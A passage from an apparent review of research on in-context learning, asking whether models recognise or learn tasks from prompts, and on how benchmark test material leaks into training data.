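Without demonstrations, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used the instruction that scored best on labelled development examples, so the tests were not strictly zero-shot. FLAN also beat its own base model on most datasets. This is better evidence than the comparison with GPT-3, because FLAN and its base model share pre-training.

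The gains were largest on tasks that people naturally phrase as requests, such as inference, question answering and translation. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks written as unfinished sentences or paragraphs. Pre-training already teaches a model to continue text, so an instruction adds little to these tasks. This pattern would make sense if pre-training had already given the model much of the ability to do the tasks, and fine-tuning mainly taught it to respond to instructions.

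When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same examples without instructions, or with only the name of the dataset, it did much worse on the held-out task clusters. Training on many tasks was therefore not enough on its own, and the instructions also mattered.

Wei and colleagues also varied the number of task clusters used for fine-tuning. They held out inference, commonsense reasoning and factual questions answered from memory, then added the remaining clusters one by one, up to seven. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off. But each new cluster also brought more datasets, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more data.

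Fine-tuning improved scores on held-out tasks only in models with 68 billion or more parameters, and it lowered them in models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity.

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, ran a similar experiment with T0, a smaller model with 11 billion weights. They held out four types of task at once: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the best ending for a text, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They picked inference partly because most people find it intuitive without ever having trained to do it.

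T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the weights. Webson, Raffel and colleagues reported T0's median score over all their prompts for each dataset, whereas each of GPT-3's published scores came from a single prompt. To test how much the choice of prompt mattered, they ran GPT-3 with ten prompts on RTE, an inference dataset. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt that Brown and colleagues had used, but its median score with the other nine was 53%, which is close to guessing.

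As with FLAN, more variety in the fine-tuning helped. T0's median scores on five held-out datasets all rose when Webson, Raffel and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49, and rose again at 55. Unlike FLAN, a version of T0 with only 3 billion weights also improved, so 8 billion weights is not a general lower limit for this kind of transfer. They suggested that the difference might arise because their model had first learned to fill in gaps in text, or because their prompts were more varied.

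The main weakness of both experiments is that the researchers could keep inference tasks out of fine-tuning but not out of pre-training. Webson, Raffel and colleagues acknowledged this, pointing to websites that list trivia questions with their answers. Like Radford and colleagues, they suspected that seeing tasks in this form during pre-training explains much of models' zero-shot performance.

The FLAN and T0 results show that training on some types of task improves zero-shot scores on others, but they do not show whether the model learned a new ability or became better at using an old one. For example, a base model might already be able to judge whether one text implies another but often misinterpret the instruction. Fine-tuning on other instructions would correct this, and its inference scores would rise. The scores would also rise if the model lacked this ability and learned it from related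 tasks.

Held-out tasks can resemble training tasks to varying degrees. T0 was trained on paraphrase datasets, which FLAN's researchers had considered too similar to natural language inference. For T0, Webson, Raffel and colleagues grouped datasets by format, a rule they admitted was imperfect.

### What a flipped label should do

Another approach changes the demonstrations rather than the model. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities that a few-shot test normally mixes together. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations only to identify the task, then relies on what it learned in pre-training to do it. In task learning, the model learns a new relation between inputs and labels from the demonstrations.

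The difference has a precise form. Let the demonstrations be pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and let $x$ be the test input. A model that only recognises tasks would make the same predictions if someone shuffled the labels among the inputs:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

On the right, the model knows which inputs and which labels appeared, but not which label belonged to which input.

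Now take the film-review prompt from the first section and swap its labels:

> A warm film without a dull minute in it. = negative
>
> The cast looks as bored as I was. = positive
>
> *(more reviews, all with the wrong label)*
>
> Two hours I would gladly have back. =

If the examples in a prompt label hostile film reviews "positive", a model that only recognises sentiment classification from the reviews and the label words will still label a new hostile review "negative", while a model that learns from the pairs will label it "positive".

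Researchers usually score these answers against the true sentiment, so a model that follows the flipped labels perfectly gets a very low score. If a model is right 90% of the time with ordinary demonstrations, the two hypotheses predict these scores:

| Labels in the demonstrations | The model only recognises the task | The model only learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
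| All flipped | 90% | 10% |
| Meaningless ("foo" and "bar") | 50% | 90% |

With meaningless labels such as "foo", the score measures how often the model follows the rule in the demonstrations. A model that only recognises the task can only guess, because nothing in its pre-training connects "foo" with bad reviews.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly all the models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels still generally produced better scores than no demonstrations.

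Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their tests. Replacing the labels with random English words led to a drop of 5 to 16 points when they scored answers in the usual way. Listing only inputs or only labels, instead of pairing them, removed most or all of the benefit. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

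Min and colleagues concluded that their models "do not learn new tasks at test time", if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. They accepted that adapting to a format is also learning in a looser sense. They inferred that prompting might fail on any task whose relation between inputs and labels a model hadn't already learned in pre-training.

Their averages include some large effects, though. Random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Labels that were all wrong lowered its score on classification tasks by nearly 10 points.

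In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the experiment and disagreed with the conclusion. They used newer models from the LLaMA and Falcon families and tried every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt. They measured the probability that a model gave the correct label as well as its accuracy. If that probability drops from 95% to 60%, the model's answer and accuracy stay the same, but the labels have clearly had an effect.

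By this measure, random labels almost always reduced performance when a model could do the task at all. LLaMA-2-70B did worse on all nine datasets. On SST-2, its average log-likelihood fell by 0.51, so its typical probability for the correct label fell by about 40%.

Kossen and colleagues gave several reasons why the earlier study had found so little damage from random labels. The damage grows with the number of demonstrations, and Min and colleagues mostly used no more than 16. It also grows with model size, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights. On some of their datasets, models may have been close to guessing even with correct labels, in which case random labels could not have lowered accuracy much.

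Pan and colleagues had already seen this dependence on size when they tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. With correct labels, accuracy rose with model size, so the gap was small for small models and grew with size. Min and colleagues' finding therefore holds best for small models with short prompts.

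Random labels might also do little harm because the prompt still contains real inputs from the dataset, which could prompt the model to recall text memorised from its training data. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found that demonstrations bring out memorised text, and that the inputs, without their labels, contribute most to this effect. When demonstrations improved on zero-shot scores, the improvement was strongly correlated with the amount of memorised text. A correlation can't show that memorisation caused the better scores, but it is a reason to be careful with experiments on well-known datasets.

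### Meaningless and flipped labels

Meaningless labels test learning more directly, because a model that ignores how inputs are paired with labels can only guess. Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, and randomly reassigned them for every prompt because models turned out to associate "0" with negative reviews. Small models did poorly, and extra demonstrations hardly helped them. Large models improved steadily with more demonstrations. With 16, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with meaningless labels as with the real ones.

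*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports similar results with "foo" and "bar" as labels, and finds that harder tasks need larger models. On RTE, Google's PaLM was at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights, and clearly above chance only with 540 billion.

Another experiment flipped the labels on six two-way tasks. Small models barely changed their answers. The largest GPT-3 fell to about 50% accuracy, so the flipped labels stopped it from giving its usual answers but didn't get it to give the opposite ones. OpenAI's later model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have taken it to 9.7%, so it went about 84% of the way. A model that only recognised tasks would have stayed at 90.3%.

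Instruction tuning made PaLM worse at following flipped labels. The base model's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while that of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, never went clearly below 50%. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", however, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Lu, Chen and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthens a model's ability to learn from demonstrations, but strengthens its reliance on the ordinary meanings of words even more. This can't hold for every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's instruction-tuned family, followed flipped labels better than any base PaLM.

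Kossen and colleagues thought the contrast between small and large models was overstated. In their tests, small models responded to flipped labels, and large models never fully followed them. Accuracy on the flipped rule rose above guessing, but the models' predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but later made no difference. Models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" faster than flipped ones but more slowly than ordinary ones. These results would be expected if pre-training gives a model a preference that demonstrations can weaken but not remove.

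### Learning a rule or finding one

Results with meaningless labels don't prove that large models learn new tasks, because a model that can already recognise sentiment has very little to learn from "foo" and "bar". It needs to identify sentiment as the difference between the two groups, and then work out which label goes with which group. With two labels, there are only two possible assignments, so the last step takes one bit of information. Pan and colleagues similarly say of their own results that a model might match the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept from pre-training, which would be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

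A theory of in-context learning makes this more exact. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, treat pre-training text as a mixture of many hidden tasks. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can efficiently pick up one of these tasks from demonstrations with its weights fixed, and that doing so is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". In the simplest version of this idea, an ideal predictor starts with a prior probability $p(t)$ for each task $t$ and updates it on the demonstrations $D$:

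$$p(t \mid D) \propto p(t) \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid t)\, p(y_i \mid x_i, t).$$

This explains why random labels can be nearly harmless. Film reviews as inputs make sentiment classification more probable through $p(x_i \mid t)$, whatever their labels. About half of the random labels favour ordinary sentiment and half favour the flipped version, so they roughly cancel out, and the prior makes ordinary sentiment the more probable task.

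A model can follow flipped labels without learning anything new. Suppose that the mixture of tasks includes sentiment with the labels reversed, but that this task is 1,000 times rarer than ordinary sentiment, and that labels in either task are right 90% of the time. Each flipped demonstration makes the reversed task nine times more likely relative to the ordinary one. After three demonstrations, ordinary sentiment is still slightly more likely, by 1,000 to 729. After four, the reversed task is more likely, by 6,561 to 1,000, and after 16 it is almost certain.

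Real models don't behave like this ideal predictor. Kossen and colleagues found that the models' certainty levelled off well below the ideal predictor's. They also gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations in different orders. Order makes no difference in the formula, but the models' predictions favoured whichever kind came last.

Studies of pre-training suggest that task recognition and task learning partly compete. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities at successive points in pre-training and found that stronger competition between them went with worse few-shot performance. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a trade-off that depends on the training data. If rare tasks make up more of the mixture, a model gets better at selecting the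 right task from a prompt, especially when test data differ from training data, but it generalises less well if its training data are limited. The paper checks this on numerical tasks, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to language models trained on the web.

### Wrong instructions

A zero-shot prompt has no labels to change, but researchers can change its instruction. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 prompts for natural language inference. Some described the task properly, for example by asking whether the first text justifies saying the second. Others described a related task, such as judging whether one text paraphrases the other, or an unrelated one, such as deciding whether a text is sports news. Some had an irrelevant sentence about cooking in place of the instruction, and some had no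 instruction.

In most of their few-shot tests, they fine-tuned the models on the examples, but GPT-3 got 16 demonstrations in its prompt instead. They also tested T0 zero-shot. On RTE, GPT-3 did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant instructions, and worse only with no instructions.

With no demonstrations, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. The larger T0 did worse when the instruction was irrelevant or asked for an unrelated task, but not when it asked for a related task. Only T0++, which was trained on more datasets, did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind of instruction.

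Even T0++ scored 78% on RTE when the prompt asked whether the second text was grammatically correct, the same score it got with one of the proper instructions. All the texts in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed this prompt would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% when its only instruction was a remark about Middle English inflections.

This affects how to interpret experiments that hold out types of task. T0++ scored 78% on inference, which was missing from its instruction tuning, but this may not show that it generalised to an unseen type of task. If the model gets the same score when the instruction asks for something else, it can't have relied on the instruction to work out the task. Its default way of handling two texts followed by a yes-or-no question may just happen to fit inference.

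Webson and Pavlick concluded that models ignoring instructions could not fully explain their results, because removing the text between the two passages usually lowered scores a lot. However, they assumed that a person would do badly with a misleading instruction. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) identifies this as an assumption that needs testing. Someone who has to answer "yes" or "no" after a strange remark about Middle English might well guess what the experimenter wants.

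### Tasks designed to be new

All these experiments use tasks that were common in research and on the web. Recognition can't explain success on a new task, so several researchers have tried to build one.

Brown and colleagues generated five kinds of word puzzle for GPT-3. With 100 demonstrations, the model correctly removed punctuation and spaces inserted between a word's letters ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n") 66.9% of the time. It solved 40.2% of anagrams that left the first two and last two letters in place, and 15.1% of those that left only the first and last. It restored 38.6% of words whose letters had been rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". It could not reverse a word written backwards.

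With one demonstration, performance dropped by half or more, and with none GPT-3 rarely solved any of the puzzles. This dependence on demonstrations is the best evidence of learning in the GPT-3 paper. In Min and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, scores hardly improved with more than eight demonstrations. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 appeared to learn the puzzles at test time, though they could not be certain that its training text contained nothing similar. The puzzles are also difficult for GPT-3 because it processes text as word fragments, so it must have learned how each fragment is spelled.

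"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" includes a small test with invented words. After one example written by a person, the test gave GPT-3 a definition and asked for a sentence using the word. For "Gigamuru", a type of Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 described a gift from an uncle that the speaker loves to play at home. For "screeg", to swing a sword at something, it wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". All five of its sentences were at least plausible. But the Gigamuru sentence would suit any instrument, so GPT-3 needed to know only how people write about instruments. It may already have learned how to use a noun from its definition, even though this noun was new.

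Kossen and colleagues built a task from private messages between two of the researchers. A model saw some messages labelled by author, then had to say which of the two wrote another message. Nobody had published the messages, so no model could have trained on them. Every model except one small instruction-tuned Falcon did better than guessing, and larger models did better than small ones. This rules out pure recognition, because only the demonstrations reveal how each person writes. The models may still have known from pre-training that people differ in vocabulary and punctuation, and that these differences can identify an author.

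Researchers who train a model from scratch can control everything it sees. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes models trained only on sequences of inputs and outputs from mathematical functions. A model trained on many linear functions could use examples in its prompt to predict the outputs of new ones about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. The model had not seen these functions before, but it had been trained throughout on fitting linear functions, so it was learning a new case of a familiar type of task.

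*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tests in-context learning in the Pythia models, a family trained on ordinary text, with many sizes and saved stages of training. The models had to continue patterns made from arbitrary word fragments, and they did worse when the fragments were rarer. A general symbolic algorithm would work equally well on rare and common symbols, so the paper rejects an earlier claim that in-context learning works this way. The models weren't simply recalling memorised text either.

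### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

The best-known attempt at a realistic new task is Machine Translation from One Book, which Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model must translate between English and Kalamang, a recently documented language with almost no presence on the web. Its prompt contains a grammar of Kalamang written for linguists and a small amount of other material. *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a way of storing long prompts, mentions a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences alongside the book. Tanzer and colleagues' results suggested that models could learn to translate a language by reading about it.

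A grammar book contains both explanations and translated examples, and the original study did not separate them. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two by hand and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with ChrF++, which compares the characters and words in a translation with those in a reference translation.

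| Material in the prompt | Length (thousands of words and symbols) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only its translated examples | 18.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only its explanations | 81.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Its translated sentences with word-by-word glosses, reformatted | 22.7 | 33.7 | 32.8 |

The translated examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of the improvement. When translating into English, Gemini did as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but this lead shrank to 0.7 points once Aycock and colleagues arranged the example sentences more clearly and included the glosses. A difference that small means little with only 100 test sentences.

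The explanations alone still roughly doubled the score. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the share of test words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well, and the explanations gave no significant benefit beyond the words they contained. They found no evidence that the model could apply a stated grammar rule when translating. A much smaller translation model, fine-tuned for about an hour on the book's sentence pairs, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

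The researchers did not conclude that models can't use grammar at all. In another test, Gemini had to tell real Kalamang sentences from copies with their words rearranged. It did best when the prompt combined the translated examples with a summary of the language's grammatical features, such as word order. Adding the summary raised its score by up to 3 points over the examples alone.

Gemini learned something from its prompt, since it could hardly translate Kalamang without one. But on the range that Brown and colleagues described, this is some way from learning a skill from nothing, because Gemini already knew how to translate and could write English. The prompt supplied words and sentence patterns in a new language. The book's written rules, which would have required Gemini to learn in an unfamiliar way, contributed little.

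The test also gets less useful with age. *SIEVE* (2026), a paper on training models from written material, still uses it and notes that the few Kalamang resources online are essentially one grammar book. For a model trained on that book, Kalamang would no longer be a new language. *SIEVE* doesn't print any of the benchmark's examples, to keep them out of training data. Testers can also check for a leak by running a new model without the book. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.0 when translating into Kalamang this way, so a much higher score from a later model would suggest that it had already learned some of the language.

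## Searches of training data for test material

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for test material. The usual method splits each test item into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and looks for each run in the training text. Short runs produce false matches on common phrases, while long runs miss copies with small edits. For example, a 20-word sentence contains 13 eight-word runs and eight 13-word runs. Changing its tenth word would leave five of the eight-word runs intact but break every 13-word run.

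### Overlap in GPT-2's training text

Radford and colleagues removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text. To measure how much test material was left, they stored every eight-word run of the remaining text, ignoring capitals and punctuation, in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored run and rarely reports a false match.

Across the test sets of six language-modelling datasets, between 1% and 6% of eight-word sequences also appeared in GPT-2's training text, with an average of 3.2%. The test sets' overlap with their own official training sets was higher, at 5.9% on average and 13.2% for the One Billion Word Benchmark. By this measure, a model trained on those training sets would have been trained on more of the test text than GPT-2 was.

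The overlaps raised GPT-2's scores slightly. About 15% of CoQA's news passages were in the training text, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those passages. Overlap added at most one point to its overall CoQA score of 55. The questions could not have been in the training text, because CoQA came out after the text's cut-off date. On LAMBADA, leaving out every passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. Ten of the 273 Winograd questions shared a run of words with the training text, and only one appeared in a context that gave away the answer.

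### Clean and full test sets for GPT-3

Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's training data before training the model. Wherever the data shared a 13-word run with a benchmark, their program cut out the run and about 200 characters around it. It skipped runs that occurred in more than ten documents, which were mostly legal boilerplate and well-known phrases. But a bug made the program fail on long documents such as books, and by the time they found it, retraining the model would have cost too much.

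"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured how overlap between test items and training data affected GPT-3's scores. It flagged every test item that shared a run of words with the training data. The run was 13 words long for most benchmarks and shorter where the items were short. It then compared GPT-3's score on the full test set with its score on the unflagged, or "clean", items. More than half of the items were flagged on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed.

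Many flags were harmless. On DROP, a reading test, 93% of the items were flagged, but every match that Brown and colleagues inspected contained the passage, which GPT-3 gets in its prompt anyway, and not the questions or answers. But four language-modelling benchmarks based on Wikipedia and a test based on children's books were almost entirely in the training data, so Brown and colleagues left out GPT-3's scores on them.

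Brown and colleagues put an asterisk on two results, those for PIQA and Winograd. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, they flagged 29% of the items, and GPT-3's accuracy was 82.3% on the full set and 79.3% on the clean items. On Winograd, they reported flagging 45% of the questions, with accuracy 2.6 points lower on the clean ones. Their appendix gives different Winograd figures: 164 of the 273 questions flagged (60%), and accuracy of 88.6% on the full set and 86.2% on the clean questions. Checking by hand, they found 132 of the Winograd questions in the training data, though in a different format from the one they used for testing.

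These falls are smaller than the gaps between flagged and clean items. If $f$ is the share of items with flags and $A$ is accuracy, then

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{clean}} = f\,(A_{\text{flagged}} - A_{\text{clean}}).$$

On PIQA, GPT-3 got 89.9% of the flagged items right and 79.3% of the clean ones. This gap of 10.6 points appears as a fall of only 3 points because 29% of the items had flags. It is too large to be due to chance, but it has two possible causes:

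$$A_{\text{flagged}} - A_{\text{clean}} = m + d,$$

where $m$ is the benefit of having seen the flagged items in training and $d$ is how much better the model would have done on them anyway. The comparison shows only the sum.

The clean items may be harder or easier than the rest because whatever makes an item match the training text can also affect its difficulty. For example, most of the flagged anagrams in GPT-3's evaluation were trivial, such as "kayak = kayak", and on one type of anagram GPT-3 solved 76% of the flagged items but only 37% of the others. If the flagged items are instead harder than average, $d$ is negative and can hide the effect of memorisation.

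To estimate $d$ for PIQA, Brown and colleagues ran the same comparison on a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise. Its score fell by a similar amount. They suspected, but couldn't prove, that the people who wrote PIQA had copied some items from web pages and that these items were easier. For Winograd, the 109 clean questions are too few to settle the matter, since the standard error of a score on them is about 3 points.

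### The same problem in different words

These searches depend on shared wording, so they can miss semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach the solution to a test item in different words. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function to flatten a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3]]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists that it still has to unpack. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report finding another solution in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. That solution goes through the list and calls itself whenever it reaches an inner list. The two programs share very little text, but a model that has learned to solve the training problem can solve the test problem.

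The developers of Olmo 3 published its training data, so outsiders can search it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes, made up of a random 1% of the pre-training data and all of the data from later training stages. They found the closest matches to each test problem with an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar content. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge up to 100 matches per problem from each of five datasets, and a stronger model to check the ones it accepted.

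The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, but none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. The data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

It is debatable whether all of these duplicates should count as contamination. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm. In one MBPP pair, the test problem is to find the most by which 0s outnumber 1s in any substring of a binary string, and the training problem is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. They become the same problem if each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 counts as −1. Spiesberger and colleagues count such pairs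 as contamination, but recognising that a known algorithm solves a different-looking problem is close to what a programming benchmark is supposed to test.

The counts also depend on the judge's accuracy. The judge had several hundred chances to find a duplicate for each problem, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a check against hand-labelled pairs. These false positives can't explain the MBPP result, because 40% of a sample of close matches were duplicates. The CodeForces result is less certain because there were about three confirmed pairs for each affected problem, although the second check should have removed many errors. The judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and 99% of the pre-training data was not searched.

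Spiesberger and colleagues then ran developers' published filters on the confirmed pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (50 matching characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's (13 matching words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. The filters might do better on raw web text, because the Olmo team had already filtered this data and probably removed the easiest cases. Still, most developers rely on methods like these. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases and found that only the one for Gemini 2.5 mentions a check for similar meaning, and it gives no details.

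### Training on duplicates

Finding duplicates in training data doesn't show that they raise scores. To test whether they do, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original problems from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for the training examples. Each MuSR mystery is based on a tree of facts, so they duplicated it by generating a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing facts that don't affect the answer. As a control, they also tested the model on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement extended beyond the benchmark it had trained on.

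| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Other half, after training on exact copies | Other half, after training on semantic duplicates | Control, before and after training on semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, then 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1%, then 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3%, then 67.0% |

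On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half with duplicates and the half without. Recalling specific answers can't explain the gain on the half without duplicates. The model had become better at this kind of mystery, just as BERT became better at classifying film reviews after fine-tuning on thousands of them. Removing the duplicated items from the test would therefore not remove the benefit. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to MuSR changed the score by less than 3 points.

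Some of the gain on MuSR came from the quality of the worked solutions. Accuracy reached about 86% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them and about 82% when GPT-4.1 mini did. Natural duplicates on the web don't include a leading model's reasoning, so they would probably help less.

Semantic duplicates didn't help on ZebraLogic, and one way of rewriting the puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of these puzzles, so the result is hard to interpret. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the other half of the benchmark by 7 points, with standard errors of more than 3 points on each score.

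Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that the gains stop there is weak. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so the test may be too hard for the model to show any improvement. There is little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help with the science questions in ARC-Challenge. The best-matched control is HumanEval, which consists of Python problems, as MBPP does, and the model's score on it rose by almost 12 points. Training on duplicates of MBPP seems to have improved the model's Python more generally.

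A model fine-tuned only on duplicates is also trained on far more of them than a real model would be. Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate how common duplicates naturally are. Of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. To match that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through this data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates.

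For Olmo 3, this difference was absent after five passes, and when it did appear, it was partly because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The rate is also realistic only for each individual mystery. Together, the duplicates made up 5% of the data, whereas the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore estimates what would happen to a benchmark as common in training data as MBPP.

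Other experiments found little or no benefit for unseen items. *Hubble* (2025) mixed test items from several benchmarks into its models' pre-training data. The models began to memorise items after a single copy, but they mostly did no better on held-out items from the same benchmarks, and did worse on held-out WinoGrande items. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) mixed copies of the MATH test set into pre-training data, tested the models on modified versions of the problems, and concluded that the gains came from memorisation. Both studies added the items during pre-training, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues used fine-tuning with detailed reasoning. This may explain the different results better than the rewording does, because fine-tuning on exact copies also improved scores on the other half of MuSR.

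### Translation pairs in PaLM's training data

A model can also get practice at a task from training data unrelated to any benchmark. Radford and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned tasks from demonstrations that occur naturally on the web. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) measured how many such demonstrations of translation were in the training data of Google's PaLM.

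Briakou and colleagues divided the training data into passages of up to 2,048 word fragments and used a language identification program to find those containing English and one of 44 other languages. These made up 1.4% of the data. Many contained no translation, only something like a foreign name or unrelated text from the same web page, so they used another model to match sentences with the same meaning across the two languages. They found over 30 million translation pairs, in 0.34% of the passages. Every language had thousands of pairs, and the most common ones had more than a million each. They concluded that "none of these languages is truly zero-shot" for translation.

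The true number is higher, because the method finds only whole sentences. It would miss the remark in GPT-2's training text that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum".

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for items from a German–English translation test and flagged 25% of them. The matches they inspected were all in one language, without paired translations, and most were snippets about events in the news. The search was a reasonable check for test contamination, but it could not show how many other German sentences appeared next to their English translations in the training data.

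Briakou and colleagues also tested whether the pairs mattered by training smaller versions of PaLM with and without them. In a model with 1 billion weights, removing the pairs lowered zero-shot scores for translating common languages into English by 7.4 BLEU points. Five-shot scores fell by 5.9 points, so five demonstrations did not make up for the missing pairs. In a model with 8 billion weights, the loss was about 2 to 3 points in several settings. Larger models may need the pairs less, perhaps because they learn more about translation from other text. Nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size of 540 billion weights, so it is unclear how much the pairs contributed to its published scores.

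The pairs also showed how people label translations. Researchers usually prompt with the English name of a language, such as "French:", but writers on the web also use the language's own name for itself, "Français:". Prompting with that name instead raised PaLM's average zero-shot score for translating out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a measure based on matching characters. Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often, 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five demonstrations, the choice of label made no difference.

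### When leaked test items stop mattering

The effect of a leaked item can fade if training continues long enough. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024) trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion weights from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times. They compared the models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on 10,000 others they had left out. They measured the length of training against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 word fragments of training text per weight.

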